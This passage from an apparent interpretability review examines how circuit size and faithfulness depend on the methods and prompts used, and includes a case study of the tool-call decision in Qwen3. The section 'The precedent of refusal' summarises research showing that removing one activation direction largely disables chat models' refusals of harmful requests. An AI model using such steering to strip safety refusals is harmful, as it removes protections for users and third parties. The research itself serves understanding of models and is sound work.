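A pruned graph describes only one prompt, whereas faithfulness tests usually cover many. Another prompt may activate different features even if the behavior is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialized as the transcoder grew, so the number of nodes depends partly on how many features the transcoder has learned. This is a problem when comparing checkpoints. If each checkpoint has its own transcoder, a falling count may reflect a change in the transcoder, and if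 all of them share one, that transcoder may fit some checkpoints better than others.

Freezing attention also leaves out how the model chose which tokens to attend to. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it, "Sally". The graph for this prompt has direct edges from the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show how the model found that word. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Such graphs can look sparse because they omit the computation that selected the answer. Circuits built from attention heads and their edges can include that computation.

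By default, graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so it may answer a question because those features are inactive.

Influence is a prediction about what would happen if a feature changed, so researchers have to check it by changing the feature. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the predictions. They found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader comparison, the approximation underlying the graph responded similarly to the real model one layer after a change, but the two diverged increasingly in later layers. They also note that direct effects are almost guaranteed to match the predictions if attention stays frozen, so the informative predictions are those about indirect effects.

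Features with high influence don't necessarily control the answer, either. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to change which state capital Gemma-2-2B names by suppressing features related to one state and boosting features related to another. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states when they chose features by meaning, but for only 4.2% when they chose the most influential features, up to the same total influence. They tried several combinations of features for each pair and counted the best, which inflates the 72.8% figure, but random features tested the same way succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Influential features plausibly did worse because many of them do general work, such as signaling that a place name comes next. Hanna and Ameisen suggest something similar for planning features, which carry only a small share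 of the influence even though changing them changes the output.

### Sparse circuits among ordinary neurons

If ordinary neurons gave equally sparse results, researchers could do without a trained dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford. They used Llama 3.1 8B and subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" for "is". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences. Then, on 40 new pairs, they replaced every neuron outside the top k with its average activation. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the top k. (They call the result of this test completeness, but it has nothing to do with the completeness score of a graph.)

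About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. This is much stronger evidence than a pruned graph because it shows that the neurons were nearly sufficient. However, the count leaves out attention heads.

The circuits were this small because of the choice of units and the choice of attribution method. An MLP block first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of that output vector as the neurons. Circuits made of the activations were about 100 times smaller, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a model's activations. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a method that freezes the nonlinear steps much as an attribution graph does, closed that gap.

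The connections were far less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. The same behavior can therefore look localized when we count neurons but widely distributed when we count edges.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they contributed to the output. It remains unclear from this dispute which unit gives the sparsest account of more complex behaviors, but neurons are clearly more practical for studying training because they exist in every checkpoint, need no extra network, and leave no error nodes.

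They are harder to interpret, though. Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the output score, then picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The size of this mechanism is therefore 257, 23 or 6, depending on whether we count all the neurons kept, those picked by hand, or the groups.

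### Grouping the nodes

An attribution graph often contains several features that do the same job on a given prompt, so researchers group them into supernodes. In one acronym example, three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered. Grouping by hand takes one to two hours per graph, and several projects automated it in 2026.

Birardi and Paulo run each feature on a few related prompts and group features that respond to the same words. For the Dallas question, their graph of Gemma-2-2B had 1,182 features. Their method put 458 of them into eight groups, while a human annotator had put 21 into five groups. The larger set had a higher completeness score (0.83 against 0.70) and a higher replacement score (0.53 against 0.30), but it was hardly better for controlling the model. Boosting the automatically grouped features for Dallas, Texas and Austin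 changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, and boosting the human-selected ones did so for 38.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups called supernodes. On 15 graphs, human annotators had grouped an average of 34 features into 6.6 supernodes. The automated method grouped an average of 27 features into 7.1 supernodes when given only the 50 most influential features, and 208 into 8.3 when given the full pruned graphs. The number of supernodes appears much more stable than the number of features, partly because the method forms its groups from the top 50 features and rarely adds new groups later. Without a final step that merges and drops groups, the average for the full pruned graphs was 11.1 supernodes instead of 8.3.

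The choice of unit also affects what share of the units can be grouped. On 100 questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues could place 60% of transcoder features in a group, but only 22% of neurons.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons by which input words they depend on and which outputs they promote. The researchers choose the number of clusters, which they set to 64 for the capitals questions, so that number can't be evidence about the model. The effect of switching clusters off is better evidence. On the Dallas question, switching off most of them had little effect, but without one cluster related to capital cities, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93%.

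Groups can also be coherent without corresponding to the steps of a mechanism. Earlier work found that models add numbers along two parallel pathways, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups, only 12 of which were named for an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to surface details such as particular digits or plus signs. Yet when a language model was asked which of ten features belonged to a group, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

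## When does a smaller count mean a simpler mechanism?

A small circuit or a sparse attribution graph may not mean that a model does something in a simple way. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing two models that behave alike but differ internally, or by deliberately shrinking one model's circuit. In such experiments, the number of components in the circuit or graph has fallen sharply while the model's behavior barely changed.

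### Fewer features, but not always fewer edges

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi made two versions of GPT-2 small that were equally good at IOI, each preferring the right name in more than 99% of sentences. Both started from OpenAI's released model and trained on the same billion additional tokens in the same order. The standard version trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The robust version trained adversarially. On each batch, an attack nudged the token embeddings in ten steps to increase the model's prediction error, and the model then trained on an even mix of its normal error and its error under attack. After training, the attack raised the standard model's error by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

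Elimadi then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations and counted the features that were active at the positions that matter for IOI. The standard model had 1,612 and the robust model had 1,196, or 26% fewer. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the attribution, compared with 343 in the standard model, although the 276 were a slightly larger share of the model's active features.

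Circuit size gave a less consistent answer. Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG, tested circuits at a fixed series of sizes, and recorded the first size that reached each faithfulness target:

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

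At 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 85% the two circuits are the same size, and at 95% the robust model's circuit is an eighth the size of the standard model's. Which model's behavior appears more localized therefore depends on the percentage tested.

The underlying faithfulness values explain the reversal:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
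| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's faithfulness curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in circuit size. At 1,000 edges the models are only 4 points apart, but the robust model is already above the 90% target, which the standard model doesn't reach until 4,000 edges. The 95% result is more reliable because the gap at 2,000 edges is 8 points. However, the robust model meets the 95% target at 2,000 edges and then falls below it at 4,000.

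Elimadi repeated the comparison with five more robust models, trained against attacks of different strengths, and with a second pair trained on different text. At 90% and 95%, every robust model had a smaller circuit than its standard counterpart. The result at 70%, where the standard model had the smaller circuit, was less consistent, and in the second pair the robust model needed fewer edges. Elimadi argues that anything below 85% is too unfaithful to count as a circuit. Even if we ignore the 70% row, the same 26% drop in features accompanies no measurable change in circuit size at one target and an eightfold drop at another. The number of active features is therefore a poor substitute for circuit size.

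### Shrinking a circuit on purpose

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to need fewer edges for one chosen behavior. The method leaves the original weights fixed and adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained. It then repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Prune the lowest-ranked 30%, so that they carry values from the corrupted prompt.
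3. Heal the model by training the adapter until predictions made through the remaining edges come close to the original model's.
4. Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The accuracy test is usually easier to pass than a faithfulness target.

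Senthil Kumar applied the method to four behaviors (IOI, subject-verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing a Python function's documentation) in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The average reduction was about 18-fold for IOI and repeated sequences but only 2.7-fold for Python documentation. In one of the two exceptions, the condensed circuit had 1,877 edges, while the original model's circuit had 798.

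A control experiment ran the same loop without training the adapter. Its circuits were 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so almost all of the reduction came from changing the weights and very little from searching more carefully. (Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also shrank circuits, but much less.)

In the median run, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. The effect was specific to the chosen behavior. After Senthil Kumar condensed IOI, an ordinary search found a circuit for it about 16 times more easily, while the other three behaviors were no easier to localize. A circuit can therefore become many times smaller while the model gives nearly the same answers, so a drop in circuit size during training isn't evidence that the model has learned to do something new.

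IOI in GPT-2 small offers some evidence about whether the mechanism itself became simpler, because researchers already know what many of the heads do. They have documented roles for 17 of the 24 heads in the condensed circuit, compared with 25 of the 61 heads in an ordinary circuit of similar accuracy. Condensation kept all three main name movers and dropped three of the eight backups. Across all the models and behaviors, the ordinary circuit typically contained every edge of the condensed one. This suggests that condensation mostly removed the need for extra parts around an existing mechanism, rather than replacing that mechanism with a simpler algorithm. The count also leaves out any computation that moved into the adapter or happens inside each head.

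Only small circuits can be tested for minimality by checking every subset of their edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰, which is too many to check. Senthil Kumar checked every subset of the 19 condensed circuits with 13 edges or fewer. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset passed the accuracy test. In seven of the other eight, between one and three edges were unnecessary. In the eighth, the loop had stopped at 12 edges although 3 were enough. This test covers only the edges inside each circuit, so a smaller circuit made of entirely different edges could still exist elsewhere in the model.

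### Models trained to be sparse

Training can also make a model sparse in general, without targeting one behavior. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) modified already trained models so that each attention head could switch off its connection between any two tokens. They then trained the models further to use as few connections as possible while keeping prediction error below a limit. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with almost no increase in error.

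As a result, circuits in the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges to explain 90% of the logit difference on standard tasks. When GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a repeated string, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9. Attribution graphs also became easier to read because fewer heads carried each edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence that passed from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the exact ratios depend on that favorable choice.

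Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made models sparse from the start. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple coding tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model with the same prediction error. (An edge in this work is a single nonzero weight, so the counts aren't comparable with edges between heads.)

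Some of these circuits are simple enough to explain completely. One model uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar algorithm despite having much larger circuits. If so, the extra size doesn't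 reflect a more complicated algorithm.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also warn that circuit size is only a proxy for how understandable a model is. In some of their harder tasks, even small circuits had parts that did several jobs at once.

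### Duplicates and backups

Suppose that any one of ten heads can carry the right name to the output and produce the full effect on its own. A sufficiency test has to keep only one of them, so it gives a circuit size of one even though the mechanism is spread over ten heads. A necessity test that removes one head at a time finds no effect, so none of the heads appears to matter.

Self-repair causes the opposite error. It can make an important head look dispensable and push it far down the ranking, so that a local mechanism appears to need a large circuit.

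Backup heads are one cause of self-repair. Elimadi summarizes earlier research that found self-repair in many families and sizes of language model and identified other causes. One is the normalization step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head's output can make the vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller length amplifies what is left. If the other heads contribute 4 to the right name in a vector of length 10, their contribution after rescaling is 0.4, but if the removal reduces the length to 8, it becomes 0.5. Another cause is that some late heads normally erase part of what earlier heads wrote, so they erase less when that earlier output is missing.

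Self-repair distorts rankings and removal tests more than it distorts the faithfulness test, where any backup outside the circuit carries corrupted values and can't help. Removing a component together with its likely substitutes can reveal hidden backups. Elimadi did this for circuits of 10 to 14 components, and the comparison between the two models came out the same, but Elimadi didn't test the much larger circuits that reached 90% and 95%.

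### One behavior, many circuits

A model may also contain several circuits that each pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. They found multiple circuits that reproduced the same behavior, and single circuits with more than one valid interpretation.

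In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They searched for a set of edges that could perform IOI with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, about as many as chance would produce.

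Removing either circuit also reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Each circuit therefore looked both sufficient and necessary, and a researcher who had found only one could easily have taken it for the only IOI mechanism.

Chen and colleagues then found a circuit for the same task with three edges. When they ruled out any one of the three, the search still found another good circuit. The same behavior in the same model can thus have a circuit of three edges or more than a thousand, depending on the search and the test.

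They conclude that several mechanisms coexist when the model runs normally, unlike backups that take over only after damage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that many circuits can pass the tests. They used zero ablation and scored the circuits by accuracy, which is more lenient than faithfulness. With 32,491 edges available, an optimizer may also assemble a route that the intact model doesn't rely on.

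However, the parts of a given circuit are not interchangeable. Senthil Kumar replaced the heads that fed the output in each condensed circuit with other heads from the same layers. In 30 of 32 cases, accuracy fell to chance or below. Alternative circuits may still exist, even if their parts can't be swapped one by one.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Even with a fixed model and method, the circuit depends on the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched edges in GPT-2 small one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

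They then drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56. Overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. Many of the circuits were also inaccurate, and those from the random samples gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time on average. Part of the instability may therefore come from failed searches, and better methods could reduce it.

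Méloux and colleagues tried seven versions of a circuit search on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a range of years with a later year. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally accurate, with error rates of 19% or 20%, but they ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The search settings alone can therefore change circuit size almost threefold.

The choice of prompts also determines how many mechanisms end up in one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks in one dataset. In the first task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to add numbers. In the second, it had to remember which object was in which box. Circuits consisted of the top 5% of edges, and their faithfulness on each task was:

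| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit was useless for the box task and the box circuit was nearly useless for addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the search returned a single circuit that worked for both. Both separate circuits contained 28% of its edges, only one contained another 70%, and neither contained the remaining 2%. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

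The same can happen within what looks like a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, the subject matter or the number of items, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

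A narrow set of prompts can make a behavior look localized to a few components because it captures only one of the mechanisms behind the behavior. Explaining the behavior on more varied prompts may take a larger circuit that combines several mechanisms.

### When two circuits look alike

Researchers often compare models by how many parts their circuits share, but this can be misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense model with those in a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. Many heads had equal scores, so the overlap depended on how ties were broken. It was 0.67 when the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, but 0.03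 when Sheng and Fu broke them at random. The software's tie-breaking rule could therefore make the models appear to share a mechanism.

High overlap between circuits can also be a side effect of their size. Extracting a circuit twice from the same sparse model produced two sets of connections with an overlap of about 0.8, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

Comparisons of circuit size were more repeatable. Sheng and Fu ranked models by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. Size is therefore useful for comparisons, but a repeatable ranking doesn't show that each extraction found the same parts. Different parts don't imply a different algorithm either, since a model can keep an algorithm while changing the heads that carry it out.

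Running each of two circuits on the other's prompts compares them more directly than measuring how many components they share. Hanna and colleagues did this for several tasks in GPT-2 small and found that the overlap in components explained 74% of the variation in how well one task's circuit worked on another task. Overlap is therefore a useful clue, at least when the circuits are known to be faithful.

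### Comparing two models

Researchers can attribute a difference in circuit size to the models themselves only if the models are equally good at the task. On the year-range task, Elimadi's robust model used 36% fewer features than the standard model, a larger reduction than on IOI. But it was also worse at the task. The total probability it gave to later years exceeded the total for the other years by only 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the standard model. A weaker behavior may involve fewer features, so Elimadi doesn't count this result as independent support.

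The prompts, the ranking method and the graph also have to match for counts to be comparable. In GPT-2 small, Elimadi counts 32,491 edges and Senthil Kumar counts 2,041, because the second graph merges the inputs of all the heads in a layer. A circuit of 500 edges would be 1.5% of the first graph and 24% of the second. The choice of component matters too. In Gemma-2 models, Li and Subramani sometimes found identical circuits for IOI and a logic task when they used whole heads and MLP blocks, but never when they used neurons.

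Researchers should also report the sizes they tested and the whole faithfulness curve, or at least the circuit size needed to reach each of several faithfulness targets. Elimadi's figure of 1,000 edges means only that the circuit missed the target at 512 edges and met it at 1,000. In Sheng and Fu's experiments, one of the size rankings changed when they relaxed the limit on prediction error from 0.04 to 0.08, though it was stable under other changes to the method.

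Finally, a comparison needs an estimate of how much the count varies by chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 random samples of the prompts and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Resampling prompts measures uncertainty about the circuit of one trained model. To find out whether a kind of training reliably shrinks circuits, researchers also have to repeat the training with different random seeds, which is rarely practical for large models. A safeguard that takes less compute is to measure circuits for unrelated tasks at the same checkpoints. If those shrink by the same factor, the model has probably become sparser in general, and the change provides little evidence about the behavior of interest.

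## How many components does the decision to call a tool need?

Gong and colleagues tested how localized the decision to call a tool is in Qwen3-8B, and the answer varied widely with the test. In one test, a single vector was enough to flip the decision. In a second, 18 components were enough to restore it. In a third, which corrupted everything outside the circuit, even 1,075 components reproduced only 81% of the behavior. These results can all be true because each test leaves a different part of the model running normally.

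### One verb and one token

To isolate the decision, the team took programming tasks from four public collections and offered the model a single tool, which writes files. They wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the verb. In one pair, the first prompt began "Save the function body in solve.py" and the second replaced "Save" with "Explore". The team used five verbs to request action (add, build, complete, save, write) and five to request discussion (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study).

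The team kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb switched the first generated token from the tool-call marker to ordinary text. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. In each pair, the "write"-type request is the clean prompt and the "discuss"-type request is the corrupted one.

### One direction at layer 24

In the early layers, the difference that affects whether the model calls the tool is at the verb. By layer 24 of 36, it has moved to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its first output token. When Gong and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at that position from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, the model called the tool on all 200 held-out pairs.

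They then reduced this state to a single vector:

tool-call vector = average over 300 pairs of (state on "write" prompt − state on "discuss" prompt).

Adding the vector to the "discuss" prompts raised the tool-call marker's average logit from 25.11 to 32.50, slightly above its normal value of 32.28 on the "write" prompts. Subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the logit to 24.80. Both interventions flipped every decision. In a separate control, random vectors of the same length triggered calls on 18.7% of "discuss" prompts and stopped 2.3% of calls on "write" prompts, so the vector's direction mattered far more than its length.

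### Eighteen components, or more than a thousand

To find the components behind the decision to call a tool, the team first used the pruning algorithm ACDC, which left a core of 18 components and 63 edges. Inserting the core's clean outputs into the corrupted run restored 100% of the difference between the two prompts.

Two controls greatly weaken this result. Random sets of 18 components restored 97.7%, only 2.3 percentage points less than the core. Corrupting the core in the clean run removed only 60% of the difference, so other components carried a large part of the decision without it.

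They also ranked edges with EAP-IG and measured a faithfulness curve on 100 pairs. A positive logit difference means that the circuit favors a tool call:

| Edges kept | Components | Core components included | Faithfulness | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 139 | 17 of 18 | −0.01 | −13.1 |
| 2,000 | 229 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | −13.4 |
| 10,000 | 553 | 18 of 18 | 0.28 | −5.2 |
| 20,000 | 708 | 18 of 18 | 0.45 | −0.6 |
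| 50,000 | 937 | 18 of 18 | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 1,075 | 18 of 18 | 0.81 | 9.3 |

With 20,000 edges, the circuit recovers almost half of the difference but still slightly favors an ordinary reply. Recovering more than 80% takes 100,000 edges. A model with Qwen3-8B's layers and heads has about one or two million edges, depending on how researchers count inputs that several heads share, so the 100,000-edge circuit contains roughly 5% to 10% of them. That circuit includes 1,075 components, about 90% of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks.

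These figures are upper bounds and may be loose, because the curve comes from EAP-IG alone, which badly overestimated circuit size for single exam questions.

### Why the answers are compatible

A direction in the residual stream is a quantity that many components can write and many others can read, not a component itself. The decision to call a tool can therefore depend on a single direction even when many components contribute to it.

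Gong and colleagues found that many components contribute to the vector and many respond to it. In layers 20 to 23, where most of the vector forms, MLP blocks supplied 78% of the change along its direction and attention heads supplied the rest. They also restored components after layer 24 one at a time in the "discuss" run, where the model called the tool 3.6% of the time, and several could each flip a large share of the decisions alone. Restoring the MLP block in layer 34 raised the rate to 53%, the one in layer 27 to 52%, and a single head in layer 25 to 40%.

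The tests also differ in what they leave free to respond:

- Adding the vector changes one state and leaves every later layer intact, so the normal readers can act on it.
- Replaying the core inserts 18 outputs that carry upstream results with them, and every component downstream can respond. This is probably why random sets do almost as well.
- The EAP-IG test corrupts everything outside the circuit, so the circuit has to include every step that writes, relays or reads the state.

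All 18 core components are in the 2,000-edge circuit, which has a faithfulness of about zero, yet replaying those 18 components' clean outputs restores the full difference. For similar reasons, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several checks instead of one score.

The vector is therefore a compact way to control the decision, but this doesn't imply that a small circuit computes it. Only the count of 1,075 components is a circuit size, not the count of one direction.

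### The precedent of refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar control direction for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they extracted one vector per chat model from differences in average activations. Removing its direction at every layer and position largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector made the model refuse harmless ones.

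Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, counted the edges that carry this effect. They treated the run with the added vector as clean and the run without it as corrupted, and they considered only edges from the insertion layer onward. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 900 edges in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 in Qwen3-8B, or 8% to 11% of the edges considered. In the two smaller models, random circuits twice as large reached less than 10% faithfulness. Because the vector was already in place, these counts cover only the edges needed to turn it into a response.

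The refusal vector is also not unique, so a vector that flips a behavior may be only one of several that can. Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but their circuits were largely interchangeable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions with a shared core. Steering along any of them had similar effects on behavior, but removing directions showed that refusal had several components.

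### The same core in larger models

Gong and colleagues repeated the ACDC search on four sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the share of the clean-versus-corrupted difference that each test restored or eliminated:

| Model | Core components | Core edges | Restored by core | Restored by random set | Eliminated by corrupting core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 54 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
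| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 69 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 63 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.41 |

The core is the same size in all four models, but the last column shows that the decision is less localized in the larger ones. Corrupting the core eliminates almost the entire difference in the smallest model, while 59% of it survives in the largest. The larger models appear to be more redundant, with other components either doing the same work in parallel or taking over when the core is corrupted. Part of the decline in the core's effect may simply be because 20 components are a much smaller share of a 14-billion-parameter model.

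The four models are finished models that Alibaba trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show what happens during training. The prompt pairs also differed somewhat between models, because the team chose verbs and filtered pairs for each one.

### How the state forms

Gong and colleagues found that the model was already inclined to call the tool and that "discuss" suppressed this, rather than "write" switching tool calling on. The average probability of a call was 85% with neutral verbs such as "handle" or "process" and 0.4% with "discuss"-type verbs.

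The model's inclination to call a tool comes from the fixed text around the request. Deleting the template for formatting a tool call reduced the probability of a call to almost zero for both neutral and "discuss"-type requests. With only the template, it was above 99% for both. The tool's description makes the model more sensitive to the wording of the request, and the effect of a verb depends on what the tool does. "Review", for example, produced calls 4% of the time when the tool wrote files and 100% of the time when it submitted reviews.

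To see how suppression works, the team used transcoders to split the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into features. They multiplied each feature's difference in activation between the two prompts by how far its output points along the tool-call vector. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much as those more active on "write" prompts. Most of the "discuss" features in the largest labeled group pushed against the vector. One of them promoted words such as "none" and "nothing".

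Switching off five suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3% to 25.5%. Switching off five random suppressing features from the same layers had no such effect. But switching off the original five closed less than 9% of the gap between the two prompts along the vector, so the rest of the suppression must be spread more widely.

Swapping MLP outputs between runs provides stronger evidence that these layers act through the vector. When the team replaced all the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 in the "discuss" run with those from the "write" run, the call rate rose from 3% to 95%. They then restored a single number at layer 24, the state's original position along the vector's direction, and the rate fell to zero. The reverse swap had a much weaker effect, with 93% of calls on "write" prompts still occurring.

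This account also implies that the circuit counts can miss the components that create the model's inclination to call a tool. The formatting template is identical in both prompts of a pair, so the counts reflect how the verb changes that inclination.

### From coding prompts to agent runs

The circuit counts come only from the coding pairs, but Gong and colleagues also tested the vector on requests for web searches, database queries and emails. After they adjusted its length, it flipped every decision in both directions on 100 pairs of each kind.

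A harder test used τ²-Bench, which simulates multi-turn customer service conversations. In its telecom conversations, Qwen3-8B had 16 to 43 tools and 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of history. Prompts are hard to match in live runs, so the team took points where the model was about to call a tool or reply, and applied the original coding vector there. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls. Random vectors of equal length stopped 1.5% of calls and turned no text replies into calls.

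Each of the seven models had its own vector, and the results varied widely. Subtracting the vector stopped between 36.7% of calls (in Qwen3-8B) and 97% (in Qwen3-14B). Adding it produced calls on 92% of turns in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B, even though that model's vector was derived from telecom conversations.

These tests measured only the next token, not whether the agent completed its task. They show that the model reuses a state across settings, but the team acknowledges that different components may produce that state for different requests, so the vector's transfer is not evidence that the coding circuit transfers.

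Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result using a different method in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They ranked ordinary questions by how likely the model was to call a tool, then took the difference between the average states at the top and bottom of the ranking. In Qwen3-4B, adding twice this vector raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. The vector also suppressed calls to six tools not used to derive it.

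But they found that the position along this direction doesn't always determine whether the model calls a tool. When they forced every question to the same position, raising that position increased Gemma-4-E4B's call rate from 1% to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's only from 1% to 16%. Forcing questions to one position erases their differences along this direction, which adding a vector preserves. Qwen3-4B's decision probably depends on both this direction and other information about the question.

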